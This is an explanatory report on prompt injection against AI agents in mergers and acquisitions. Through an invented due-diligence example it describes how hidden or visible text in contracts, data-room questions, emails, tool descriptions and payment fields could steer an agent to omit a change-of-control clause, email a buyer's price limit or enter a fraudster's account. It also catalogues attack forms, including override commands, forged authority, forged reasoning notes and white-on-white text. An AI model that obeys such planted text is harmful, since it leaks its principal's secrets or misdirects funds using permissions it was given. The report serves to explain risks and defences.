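# Prompt injection against AI agents in mergers, acquisitions and other high-stakes work

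## What is prompt injection, and why do AI agents obey it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text that gets the model to follow instructions that neither the software's developer nor its user authorised. The attack matters most for AI agents, which connect a language model to tools such as a mailbox or a file store. The model reads what the tools return and chooses further actions until it has finished a task. An agent that follows the attacker's text can send a file or move money with the permissions of the person it works for, whereas a chatbot would write a bad answer.

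In an invented example, a manufacturer called Harrow wants to buy Brightwell, one of its suppliers. Before committing, Harrow examines Brightwell's business, a process called due diligence. It has an AI agent read the several hundred documents in Brightwell's data room, an online repository where a seller shares company documents with potential buyers. The agent can also open Harrow's own files, send email and prepare payments. Someone who plants text in one of those documents might get the agent to ignore a damaging contract clause, reveal by email the highest price Harrow will pay, or put a false account number in the payment instructions.

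### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes which token is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats. In a product built on a model, software combines text from several sources into this single sequence. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) lists the usual parts: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools, and the output of each tool the model has used, including any web pages, emails and documents.

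Providers' programs insert role tags, short markers that show where the developer's message, the user's turn or a tool's output begins and ends. The tags also indicate rank. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended order, in which the developer's message outranks the user's and the model should treat tool output as information rather than instructions. But the tags are only more tokens in the same sequence. Whether the model follows this order depends on what it learned in training, because nothing else in the model enforces it.

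Training also pushes models towards obeying, because developers want them to follow instructions. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a chatbot's instructions can occur anywhere in its input, and gives an example with no attacker. A simulated email client, running on the model Phi-3-medium, was set up to summarise messages and never act on requests inside them. When a message about a team event asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, the model sent one.

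### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model produces text, and if that text is a tool call (a structured request to run a function with certain parameters), the surrounding program runs the function, adds the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. InfoQ (2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where it ends when the model returns a final message for the user. OpenAI notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, each of which lengthens the prompt. Harrow's request might be twenty words, followed by hundreds of pages that other people wrote.

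Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, put the loop into notation. Write T for the user's task, M for the model, C for a tool call and O for an observation, which is whatever the tool returns. The third tool call then depends on everything before it:

C₃ = M(T, C₁, O₁, C₂, O₂)

Suppose T asks which customers could cancel their contracts if Brightwell changed hands. C₁ lists a folder and O₁ is the list. C₂ opens a supply agreement and O₂ is its text. In the normal run, C₃ opens the next contract. Now suppose someone has added a paragraph to the supply agreement, telling whoever processes the file to fetch Harrow's valuation memo and email it to an outside address. The observation changes from O₂ to O₂′, and the next call becomes:

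C₃′ = M(T, C₁, O₁, C₂, O₂′)

The task and the model are the same, but one observation differs, so C₃′ may now open the valuation memo. O₃′ would then contain Harrow's price limit, and C₄′ may email that limit to someone outside the company. The altered text also stays in the prompt, so it can affect every later call until the program drops it.

An agent has to let what it reads affect what it does next. If a supply agreement refers to a price schedule in another file, a good agent opens that file because the agreement mentioned it. Hostile text in a document can influence the agent's actions in the same way.

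### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The security company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Preamble first called the attack "command injection", according to its *5 Years of Defending AI*. Riley Goodside made the weakness public that September, according to Selvi (2022) in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence that contained an instruction to write something else instead, and GPT-3 followed the instruction. A day after Goodside's post, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. That same week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to disclose its instructions and threaten the president.

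Those were cases of direct prompt injection, in which the attacker addresses the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead places instructions in material that the model will read while working for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave the first account of this in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They found that hidden instructions on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when the user had it open beside the page. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. They also observed that an attacker might need to state only a goal and could let the model work out the steps, which suggests that a more capable model may also be more useful to an attacker.

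In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get something that the model's safety training should refuse, such as a recipe for a drug. Willison (2024) objected to calling this "prompt injection". In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, a jailbreak targets the safety filters inside the model, while prompt injection targets an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. However, Pillar Security, a vendor, points out that two widely used threat catalogues, from OWASP and MITRE, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

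The narrower usage is more helpful for agents because prompt injection and jailbreaking need different remedies. A model can refuse a jailbreak by recognising that the request is harmful. But a request to email a valuation memo is harmful only if the wrong person wrote it, and would be routine coming from Harrow's own deal team. Zverev and colleagues therefore regard training models to reject harmful prompts as inadequate here, because the problem depends on where an instruction came from.

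### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases known since the 1990s. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a website builds its query by pasting a visitor's text into the middle of a command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL gets the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately as the value for the blank, so the database never treats that text as a command.

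Willison hoped for something similar in his first post, with one input for instructions and another for data. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post saying that separate inputs looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the language model architecture of the time.

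*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a fuller version of that doubt. He calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar cure. Databases handle commands and data differently, so a defence can enforce the difference, but a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark the data for it, but the underlying technology still has no built-in distinction between the two. David C therefore thinks that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and advises them to plan for what a model could do if an attacker steered it.

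That is an argument about how present models work, and David C qualifies it with a "may". Zverev and colleagues found the same history more encouraging, because engineers developed ways to stop SQL injection and made processors and operating systems able to mark areas of memory as not executable. A formal definition of separation might help researchers develop similar protections for language models. But the comparison is imperfect, because a database can work without letting a visitor's surname influence which command it runs next, while Harrow's agent has to let the contracts influence which file it opens. A barrier as strict as the parameterised query would stop the agent from doing part of its job.

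### Can training supply a good enough boundary?

A defender of current models can argue that a perfect boundary between instructions and data is unnecessary. Businesses already cope with mistakes by spam filters and human clerks. On this view, if training makes failures rare enough, the lack of a boundary is only a theoretical concern.

Some evidence supports this reply. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's rules above the user's requests and both above third-party text. Ye and colleagues later tested several models as agents by giving them a web page that contained a fake user command to upload a file of secrets. The ordinary version of the attack succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model except a small one, gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%.

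They then paired the same command with a passage that imitated the notes a model writes to itself while reasoning and gave a justification for complying. This raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on every model tested. The style of the forged notes mattered far more than the quality of their reasoning. In a related experiment on harmful chat requests, absurd justifications, such as the user wearing a green shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. Rewording the notes to keep their argument but remove the model's characteristic style cut success from 61% to 10%.

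To find out why, the researchers built probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate which role the model assigns to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical passages inside different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then wrapped real user messages in the tag for tool output. The probes still gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88%, and "tool" never more than 20%. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probe rated the planted command least like user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it rated the command most like user text.

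Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary does not exist inside the model. Their data support a slightly weaker conclusion, since the tool tag did lower the "user" reading somewhat. They also probed only four open models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and ran the attacks on models from 2025. Newer models may well do better. The results do explain how a model can score almost perfectly against known attacks and then fail against an unfamiliar one. It has learned what the old attacks look like but still cannot reliably identify who wrote the text.

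More training of the same sort can also make a model less useful. Zverev and colleagues hid harmless questions in text that a model was supposed to process. For example, a passage whose tone the model had to classify ended by asking for the name of a group of crows. If the answer turned up in the output, the model had treated data as an instruction. No model they tested in 2024 separated instructions from data well, and fine-tuning and careful prompting either helped little or made the models less useful. Ye and colleagues give a reason to expect this loss of usefulness. A model that learns to distrust uploads in general must also distrust the uploads its user asks for.

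So "good enough" depends on what the agent can do and how many tries the attacker gets. If each planted document had an independent 2% chance of working, fifty of them would give about a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one wording will often resist similar ones, but an attacker can vary the wording. Harrow could accept such odds for an agent that summarises public news, but should not rely on them for one that can open the valuation memo and send email. David C likewise says that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

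### Whose intent?

The malicious intent in a prompt injection is the attacker's. The agent is what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that has legitimate authority and uses it for the wrong party.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case, which involved a compiler (a program that translates source code) at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory, and the compiler overwrote it. Every component did what its rules allowed. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own installation, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file.

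Harrow's agent is in a similar position. Its permissions come from Harrow, but a stranger's paragraph can determine how it uses them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) observes that attacks on agents cause harm through a combination of authorised actions rather than any single one. Harrow allows the agent to open the valuation memo and to send email, and the leak combined the two. "Obey" here means that the planted text changed the agent's next tool call. The explanation doesn't require the model to have wished Harrow ill, or to have wished for anything. Daniel's note about the team event also changed the next tool call, though he only wanted a reply.

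Hardy's fix for his deputy, the compiler, was the capability, a reference that both names a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would then write debugging output only where the user had the right to put it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no equivalent fix. Nothing inside the model ties an instruction to the authority of whoever wrote it, so a developer who wants that tie has to build it outside the model, in the program that controls whether a tool call runs.

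## Where does a merger or acquisition expose an agent to hostile text?

A company that buys another has to read thousands of documents written by other people, some of whom gain or lose money depending on what the buyer notices. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, point out that contract review differs from a chatbot conversation because the untrusted text is what the system has been asked to read. Harrow could stop its agent from browsing unfamiliar websites, but the agent has to read Brightwell's contracts to review them.

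### The invented purchase

Harrow, Brightwell and all the figures about them are invented. Brightwell's data room opened with several hundred documents and now holds 6,000, because its lawyers kept adding files as Harrow asked for them. That is a lot for a company of this size. A mid-sized acquisition can easily reach 1,500 documents, according to Mondaq's *The Hidden Risks Of AI-Generated Due Diligence*. Some deals are far bigger. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, describes diligence tasks of up to 80 million tokens, or very roughly 60 million words, in *Post-Training RLM Agents for End-to-End M&A Diligence*.

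Harrow's agent reads all 6,000 documents and writes the issues list, the list of problems for Harrow's lawyers and managers to raise with Brightwell. It can also open Harrow's own files, including a record of the highest price the board will pay. Firms rarely describe giving one agent all of this as well as email and payments, so Harrow is probably more exposed than a typical buyer.

The first possible harm is a missed clause. One customer pays Brightwell $12 million a year under a contract with a change-of-control clause, which lets the customer end the contract if Brightwell is sold. Harrow values Brightwell at twice its annual revenue of $60 million, so it offers $120 million. If the agent leaves the clause off the issues list and the customer then leaves, Harrow has paid for revenue that no longer exists. In millions of dollars, the overpayment is:

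(2 × 60) − (2 × 48) = 24

The customer might stay. But if Harrow had known about the clause and put the chance of losing the customer at one in four, it could have asked for $6 million off the price. Before the sale, it could also have asked the customer to give up its right to leave.

The second harm is a leaked price limit. Suppose Harrow's board will pay up to $135 million. If Brightwell's owners find out, they can hold out for close to that, which would cost Harrow up to $15 million more than its offer. A rival bidder who finds out can offer $136 million and buy the company.

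The third is a redirected payment, in which the agent enters a fraudster's account number and Harrow sends some or all of the purchase price there.

### The stages of a deal

At each stage of a purchase, different people can supply text that an agent reads. Firms have said much more about what they use AI for than about which permissions they give it, so the last column is partly an inference from the task.

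| Stage | What AI does | Who can write what it reads | What they could gain | Permissions it tends to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First approach | Finds and compares possible targets | Anyone who publishes online, including the target and its competitors | A better or worse picture of the target; the buyer's plans | Web access; the buyer's list of targets |
| Confidentiality agreement | Reviews drafts and proposes compromise wording | The other side's lawyers | Looser terms | Templates and past agreements; sometimes email |
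| Data room | Files documents, manages access and helps answer bidders' questions | Bidders; authors of the uploaded documents | Documents withheld from them; names of rival bidders | Search, upload, invitations, access settings |
| Due diligence | Sorts documents, extracts terms and drafts reports | The seller and its customers, suppliers, landlords and staff | A missed clause; the buyer's price limit | Whatever its user can open; often the buyer's own notes |
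| Negotiation | Turns new drafts into issues lists and writes replies | The seller's lawyers; anyone who gets into the email thread | Better terms; the buyer's price limit | Negotiating notes; drafts; email |
| Closing payment | Checks closing documents; may help prepare payments | Shareholders, advisers and banks; fraudsters posing as them | The money | Payment details; email; perhaps payment software |
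| Integration | Analyses the acquired company's systems and plans changes | The acquired company's staff and suppliers; anyone who has written to them | Altered payment details; data from either company | Broad access to both companies' systems |

### Before the buyer sees the documents

An agent can encounter hostile text before the two companies have spoken. Bain, a consultancy, says in its *M&A Report* (2026) that 45% of more than 300 executives it surveyed now use AI for mergers and acquisitions. One of its examples is a media company that collected public information, including from LinkedIn, to estimate a target's workforce and spending before making a bid. Anyone can write a public page, so a target such as Brightwell might plant text that makes it look healthier, and a competitor might plant text that makes it look weaker, though neither would know which buyer's agent would read it.

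An agent at this stage usually has no bid to leak, but the name of a target can be valuable by itself. Weinstein, Mangino and Yim note in *Liability When Stockholder's Merger Consideration is Paid to Hackers* that hackers who went after deals in the past mostly wanted information for insider trading.

The two sides then sign a confidentiality agreement. Jalpit Amin, a partner at Hogan Lovells, told Law360 that AI can do much of the early back-and-forth on these agreements, including proposing compromises (*M&A Attys Hand Tasks To 'Machines' In Careful Embrace Of AI*, 2025). If both sides work this way, each side's AI reads text that the other side controls and helps write the reply. The stakes are lower than later in the deal, but a lawyer who gets the agent to accept a loose term loosens the rules for everything Harrow or Brightwell discloses afterwards.

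The data room exposes the seller too. Datasite, which sells data rooms, announced in April 2026 that customers could connect Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to live data rooms (Datasite, 2026). Anthropic's *Datasite* listing includes tools for searching and uploading documents, inviting users, changing permissions and managing bidders' questions. Those questions are written by outsiders. If Brightwell's agent reads them and can also change who sees which files, a bidder has a reason to include instructions for the agent. A rival bidder might try to see Harrow's questions, or documents that Brightwell is holding back until later. If Brightwell circulates questions and answers to all bidders, the rival's text could also reach Harrow's agent.

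Datasite says a connected assistant retrieves only content its user is allowed to see, and that the data room logs every interaction. Ideals, another data-room company, says a user's existing access rights carry over automatically. These controls stop a junior analyst's agent from opening files that the analyst couldn't open. But Harrow's deal team can see both the customer contract and the price limit, so its agent can too. Matching the agent's permissions to its user's therefore doesn't prevent the confused-deputy problem.

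### Due diligence

Dealmakers use AI most heavily in due diligence. In a March 2026 FT Longitude survey of 1,000 senior dealmakers, half reported regular or fully embedded use at this stage and only 4% reported none, according to PE Professional's *Would You Let AI Buy a Company?* (2026). Datasite, which commissioned the survey, has an interest in a high number, but law firms' own announcements also suggest that AI use is common. Legal Cheek's *Addleshaws and Fieldfisher pick rival legal AI giants Harvey and Legora* (2026) reports that A&O Shearman and Slaughter and May have agreements with Harvey, that Linklaters has integrated its competitor Legora, and that Freshfields has partnered with Anthropic.

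*From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail one such system, LEXI, a project of the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and the law firm GÖRG. A model first sorts each document into one or more of 72 types. The type determines which questions the model answers about the document, such as which country's law governs it. For every question, the model returns an answer, an explanation and the passages it relied on, or reports that the information is absent. Lawyers check the types and the answers, and the draft report uses only answers they have reviewed.

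The tests so far are small and did not include an attacker. One used two data rooms from real German deals, with 149 documents in total. The best configuration of GPT-5.4 ranked the correct document type first for 98% of documents in one data room and 95% in the other. An expert also compared 41 extracted answers with reference answers, and all of them matched.

LEXI gives lawyers a good way to catch an invented answer, because it checks whether each quoted passage appears in the document and highlights it on the page. An omission is harder to catch. If planted text got the model to report that Brightwell's customer contract had no change-of-control clause, there would be no passage to check, and a lawyer would have to read the contract to discover the mistake. Planted text might also get the model to assign the contract the wrong type. Unless a lawyer corrected the type, the model might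 then never receive the question about change of control.

Brightwell is the most obvious suspect for planted text of this kind, because a missed clause keeps the price up, but outsiders wrote much of what is in its data room. Customers and suppliers drafted contracts, landlords drafted leases, and opponents in lawsuits wrote letters. Some of them also have reasons to hide terms from Harrow. The customer may want Harrow to discover its exit right only after closing, when Harrow can no longer negotiate the deal or walk away and the customer can threaten to leave unless it gets better terms. A supplier might likewise prefer that Harrow not notice a steep price rise due next year. These outsiders don't need access to the data room, since Brightwell will upload their documents, and they don't need to know about the sale. A paragraph planted in a contract years ago could affect whichever agent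 eventually reviews it.

Firms adopt these tools mainly to save time, and most published claims of savings come from people who sell AI or advice. Sugue (2026) reports in *Ropes & Gray develops OpenAI tool for deal diligence* that the firm says its tool will produce diligence reports in hours instead of days, but has not said when it will start using it. Pereyra (2026), writing for Harvey, puts the cost of diligence at $50 billion to $200 billion a year, which is also an estimate of Harvey's potential market. McKinsey's savings figures for its 2026 outlook came from a February 2025 survey, according to CFO Dive. Hübers and colleagues say a study of LEXI's full workflow still needs to measure how long lawyers spend reviewing and editing.

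Much of the saving, whatever its size, comes from lawyers reading less of the data room themselves. Ropes & Gray says its lawyers will still oversee the tool's output, and LEXI's lawyers check each answer. But lawyers who check the answers in an issues list aren't searching the 6,000 documents for issues the list left out.

### Negotiating the purchase agreement

The lawyers next negotiate the purchase agreement, which sets the price and determines who pays if something turns out to be wrong. In *AI in deals*, Sekhon (2026), a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, describes a matter in which AI turned a complex document into an issues list within minutes. The AI caught most of the issues but also raised several that didn't matter commercially. Sekhon warns that a seller could hide text in a purchase agreement to make a reviewing tool miss an indemnification cap, the limit on what the seller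 must repay if its promises prove false.

Dealmakers are more cautious about using AI in negotiation, where only about a third of organisations use it or are piloting it (Deloitte, 2026). But a leak would hurt Harrow most at this stage, because the price is not yet final. New drafts arrive from Brightwell's lawyers every few days, and an agent that helps with replies needs to know something about what Harrow will accept. If the agent can also send email, hostile text in one of those drafts could cause it to leak that information.

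### Closing and integration

Surveys disagree about how much dealmakers use AI at closing. In the Datasite survey, 16% used it heavily and 31% not at all. Deloitte reports that 49% use it there, but its question included pilots. Neither survey shows how many firms let AI handle payment details rather than check that the documents are complete. The redirected payment is therefore the most speculative of Harrow's three harms as far as AI is concerned, although the fraud itself has already happened.

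Weinstein and colleagues describe a case arising from a $130 million merger that reached a Delaware court in 2022. Two foundations owned shares in the company being sold. They sent the correct forms to the paying agent, the firm that distributes the price among shareholders, and named an account in Utah for the payment. Hackers then intercepted their emails with a law firm working on the deal. Posing as the foundations, the hackers asked the law firm to have the money sent to a bank in Hong Kong, and a week later they asked for the payment to be made out to a furniture trading company. The law firm passed these instructions on.

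The paying agent noticed that the new form lacked a required signature guarantee. It suggested that the buyer either insist on the guarantee, waive it and accept the risk, or change the name on its list of payees to match the new form. According to the foundations' lawsuit, the defendants were rushing to meet the closing deadline and chose the last option. The money went to the hackers, who remain unidentified. ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm sued over $3M wire transfer to fraudster's account* gives the sum as $3.1 million and reports that the law firm had tried to verify the new account by email.

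No AI was involved, but an agent preparing the payment would have read the same messages. They contained a false statement about where a shareholder wanted its money, and no commands to software. Like the people involved, Harrow's agent could enter the wrong account number because a change of bank details is normal before closing. Attempts at such fraud are common. In a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, 74% of organisations reported business email compromise in 2025, up from 63% the year before, according to Nacha's *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026).

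Hostile text can also reach a financial agent through the payment system. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test by their security company, Blue41, on the AI assistant of the online bank Bunq. They sent €0.02 to a customer account with an injection in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could then deliver a phishing message inside the bank's app. An agent that checks whether Harrow's deposit has arrived would read similar fields.

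After closing, Harrow owns Brightwell and begins combining the two businesses. Taft's *Reshaping the Deal* describes using AI at this stage to analyse personnel, IT and finance systems for duplication and possible savings. Deloitte found that 52% use or pilot AI in integration. According to CFO Dive, Accenture found that only 27% of organisations invest in generative AI for work after the deal, compared with 46% for work before it. The surveys asked about different things, and a company can run a pilot without much investment.

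Integration may be riskier than its place at the end of the process suggests. Brightwell's mailboxes, support tickets and supplier invoices are now Harrow's internal records, so Harrow may start to trust them. But customers, suppliers and strangers wrote many of them, and a change of owner doesn't make their text any safer. The agent may also have wider access than before, because its task now covers both companies. *Behind the Deal*, from the US bank Synovus, warns that criminals who get into company accounts can redirect payments and often escape notice during organisational changes. A supplier's new bank details are less likely to look suspicious when many other details are changing too.

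### Has anyone attacked a real deal this way?

There is no publicly documented case of prompt injection in a real merger or acquisition. Sekhon wrote in August 2026 that nobody had publicly reported a confirmed case in deal negotiations. That November, Heimann and colleagues wrote that there were few documented examples in any kind of automated contract review.

This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the parties to a deal sign confidentiality agreements. If Harrow found hidden text in a contract, it could demand a lower price or drop the purchase without telling anyone else, and no judge would publish what happened. By contrast, lawyers in Brazil who hid text in a court petition to influence the court's AI became known because the court caught and fined them, as Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) reports.

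A victim might not recognise the attack either. Mondaq warns that AI tools can miss change-of-control clauses in side letters even without an attack, so a buyer who later lost a customer would have little reason to suspect more than an ordinary mistake. If a buyer's price limit leaked, the seller would just appear to have negotiated well. Some people in the business are not yet looking for the problem. Bush and Gray's *Prompt Injection Hacking* lists contract review among the uses exposed to prompt injection, but the data-room company Intralinks doesn't mention it in *How to overcome AI data room risks when closing high-stake M&A deals*, a guide that covers data security, bias, confidentiality and lost oversight.

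Cases have also had little time to appear. Datasite connected outside assistants to its data rooms only in April 2026, and disputes about a purchase often begin well after it closes. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Due Diligence Applications Need Rigorous Human Oversight* (2026) warns that unchecked AI output could lead to claims of fraud or broken promises after closing. Such claims are one way an attack might eventually become public.

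The lack of reported cases suggests that criminals don't often use prompt injection to steal closing payments. A victim would be missing money and might sue, as the two foundations did, so if such thefts were common, some cases would probably have surfaced by now. The lack of reports is weaker evidence that missed clauses and leaked negotiating limits are rare, because those harms are less likely to surface.

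Sellers also have good reasons not to attempt an attack. Harrow knows who Brightwell's owners are and could sue them for fraud, which puts the purchase price at risk, and any document they planted would give Harrow a copy of the evidence. These risks may well keep attacks by sellers rare, but they do much less to deter a fraudster whom nobody can identify, or a supplier whose contract was in the files long before the sale.

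## What kinds of prompt injection are there?

Very different attacks could do Harrow the same harm, and a defence that stops one may not stop another. Four features help distinguish them: the channel through which the text reaches the agent, whether a person looking at the same material can see the text, its form (how the writer gets the model to comply), and the attacker's goal.

An attacker can usually change the answer to one of these questions without changing the others. Suppose a supplier adds white text on a white background to a contract. In that text, the supplier poses as Harrow's general counsel and asks for the valuation memo by email. The channel is a document, people can't see the text, the form is forged authority, and the goal is exfiltration, which means moving confidential data to a place the attacker can read. The supplier could make the text black, or put it in an email,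 and still pose as the general counsel to get the memo.

Whether an agent should follow an instruction in a document also depends on the user's task. Contracts are full of instructions, such as where to send notices. If Harrow asks for a summary, the agent should report the notice clause without acting on it, but if Harrow asks it to send a notice, it should use the address in the clause. Because the same words can be an attack in one setting and a legitimate request in another, *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies planted text together with the user's task and the system that reads it.

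### Channel

The text can arrive in the user's own message, a document, an email, a web page, an image, a tool description, a stored memory or a message from another agent. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises AI companies' published rules on how much authority each channel should have. Under these rules, tool results, automatically saved memories, other agents' messages and text that the user quotes have no authority. If an analyst at Harrow pastes a clause from Brightwell's contract into the chat, the model should read the clause without following any instructions in it, even though it arrived in the user's message.

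An image can contain a written instruction, such as text on a scanned page. A model that accepts images can read it, but a filter that checks only a file's stored text will miss it. This matters in a data room, where older contracts are often scans. An attacker can also influence a model by adjusting an image's pixels, without including any readable words. Damianakis and Psounis exclude such images from their classification because they contain no text to classify.

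Tool descriptions tell the model what each tool does and when to call it. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. The descriptions enter the prompt before the agent has called anything, so a malicious provider can influence an agent that never uses the provider's tool. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate channel from web pages and documents, and adds another for skill files, which are reusable written instructions that extend what an agent can do. Skill files are especially hard to check because they are supposed to contain instructions, so a filter can't reject a sentence just because it gives an order.

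Models seem to resist attacks in tool descriptions and skill files less often than attacks in retrieved content. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, five models with no added defence resisted at least 92.8% of attacks in web pages and other retrieved content. They resisted an average of 62.1% on one benchmark of malicious tool descriptions and 56.7% on one of malicious skill files. The benchmarks used different attacks, so the location of the attack may not explain the whole gap.

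Harrow can't tell whom to trust from the channel alone. Chang and colleagues sort sources by whether the system's rules label them trusted or untrusted, so an outsider's email and a colleague's fall into different categories. Some defences use such labels to limit what untrusted text can make an agent do. They could stop a stranger's email from triggering a payment, but not the same email sent from a director's hijacked account.

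### Visibility

Attackers have many ways to hide text from people while leaving it readable to a model. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists several for PDFs and web pages, including tiny or transparent letters, text behind an image or beyond the edge of the page, and fonts that display characters as blanks. Murray found hidden prompts in CVs, academic papers and theses. Almost all of those in CVs were written to get the model to recommend the candidate. But the hidden text in one paper was meant to catch reviewers who had used AI, rather than to get a better result.

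PhantomLint, Murray's detection tool, runs the same check whichever trick the attacker used to hide the prompt. It makes a picture of part of the page, uses character recognition to read the words in the picture, and compares them with the text stored in the file. It treats any words that are in the file but not in the picture as hidden. The tool found the hidden prompt in all 26 documents that Murray made to test different tricks, and its false alarm rate on real documents was about 0.09%.

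To save time, however, the tool makes this comparison only for passages that resemble known attack phrases, so it might miss a hidden paragraph written in ordinary legal language. It is also designed to let visible paragraphs through, whatever they contain.

Different programs can also extract different text from one file. Murray notes that a common PDF converter ignores text in a layer the author has switched off, while ChatGPT can still read it. Harrow would need to check the text its agent receives, which may differ from what its document viewer or search tool shows.

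A person may also see a passage without understanding it. Chang and colleagues treat this as a separate question, and their examples include encoded text. Similarly, an English-speaking lawyer could see a paragraph of Hungarian in a lease and not realise that it was addressed to an AI.

Removing hidden text is easy and worth doing, but it leaves in place a clause printed in black on page 12. Brightwell might even prefer the visible clause, because Harrow would suspect fraud if it found white text in a contract but could mistake a misleading sentence in normal type for bad drafting.

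### Form

In an open override, the attacker orders the model to drop its current instructions and follow new ones. With forged authority, the attacker claims to be someone entitled to give the order. An attacker can also imitate system formatting, such as role tags, or the model's own reasoning notes, as in the experiments by Ye and colleagues. In ordinary social persuasion, the attacker gives the model a reason to help, such as a deadline or a plausible business purpose. Finally, the text may contain only a false assertion that leads the model to the wrong conclusion, with no instruction at all.

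Damianakis and Psounis have a more systematic way of dividing up forms. They describe six decisions that a model makes before it acts on an instruction in its prompt, and they define a class of attack for each:

| What the model decides | How the attacker interferes |
|---|---|
| What the text means | Encodes, translates or rewords it so that checks miss it |
| Where it came from | Imitates the formatting of a trusted source |
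| Whether it is an instruction, and how it ranks | Gives a command or cancels earlier ones |
| Whether there is a good reason to comply | Claims authority, urgency or a business purpose |
| What situation the model is in | Invents a role, a game or a special operating mode |
| What form the reply should take | Requires a particular opening or forbids a refusal |

They present this as a simplified account of how models behave, not how they work internally. Their classes also don't fully match the forms above. They group a prose claim to be the general counsel with persuasion, and forged reasoning with imitation of system formatting.

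Distinguishing these attacks helps when building a defence. Software can remove counterfeit role tags from a contract before the model reads it. It can't filter out a writer's claim to be the general counsel in the same way, so Harrow would have to confirm the claim outside the prompt. Forged reasoning may not have tags to remove either, since the writing style accounted for most of the effect in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

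Most attacks combine more than one form. Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to label 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks, and the median template combined two of their six classes. Only 35% imitated trusted formatting and 5% disguised the wording. They also labelled 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked a defended email assistant and could revise their attempts, and found that 76% imitated trusted formatting and 69% disguised the wording.

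So a system that does well on the usual benchmarks may have faced few of the forms that people try against a live defence. These forms don't necessarily work better. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to this contest and another one succeeded. In the thirteen real incidents that Damianakis and Psounis examined, attackers often relied on a clever way of delivering a plain instruction.

Their scheme has no category for false assertions because they assume that every injection contains an instruction. Chang and colleagues assume the same. A reasonable argument for this is that if false statements counted as prompt injection, so would every lie in a contract, a problem lawyers have dealt with for centuries.

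For Harrow, though, the result can be the same. Suppose a sentence in a contract falsely states that a separate agreement covers change of control. This is a scope claim, a statement that a matter is already settled or lies outside the review. It could keep the change-of-control clause off the issues list just as well as an order to skip it. A filter that looks for instructions would miss it, so someone would have to check whether the separate agreement exists.

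### Goal

The attacker may want the agent to take an action nobody requested, take the right action with the wrong parameters, leak data, give a biased answer, or stop working. Chang and colleagues draw the most useful distinction, between attacks that change which actions an agent takes and attacks that change only the contents of those actions. Suppose Harrow asks its agent to pay Brightwell's shareholders. A defence that restricts the agent to approved actions could block an unrequested email, but it would allow a payment to the wrong account, because payment is an approved action.

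Exfiltration can involve either kind of change. The agent might send an unrequested email, or it might add the attacker to the recipients of a report that Harrow did ask it to send. In the second case the report still reaches the right people, so Harrow won't discover the leak by checking that the agent finished its task. An attack that disables the agent is easier to spot, because the work doesn't get done.

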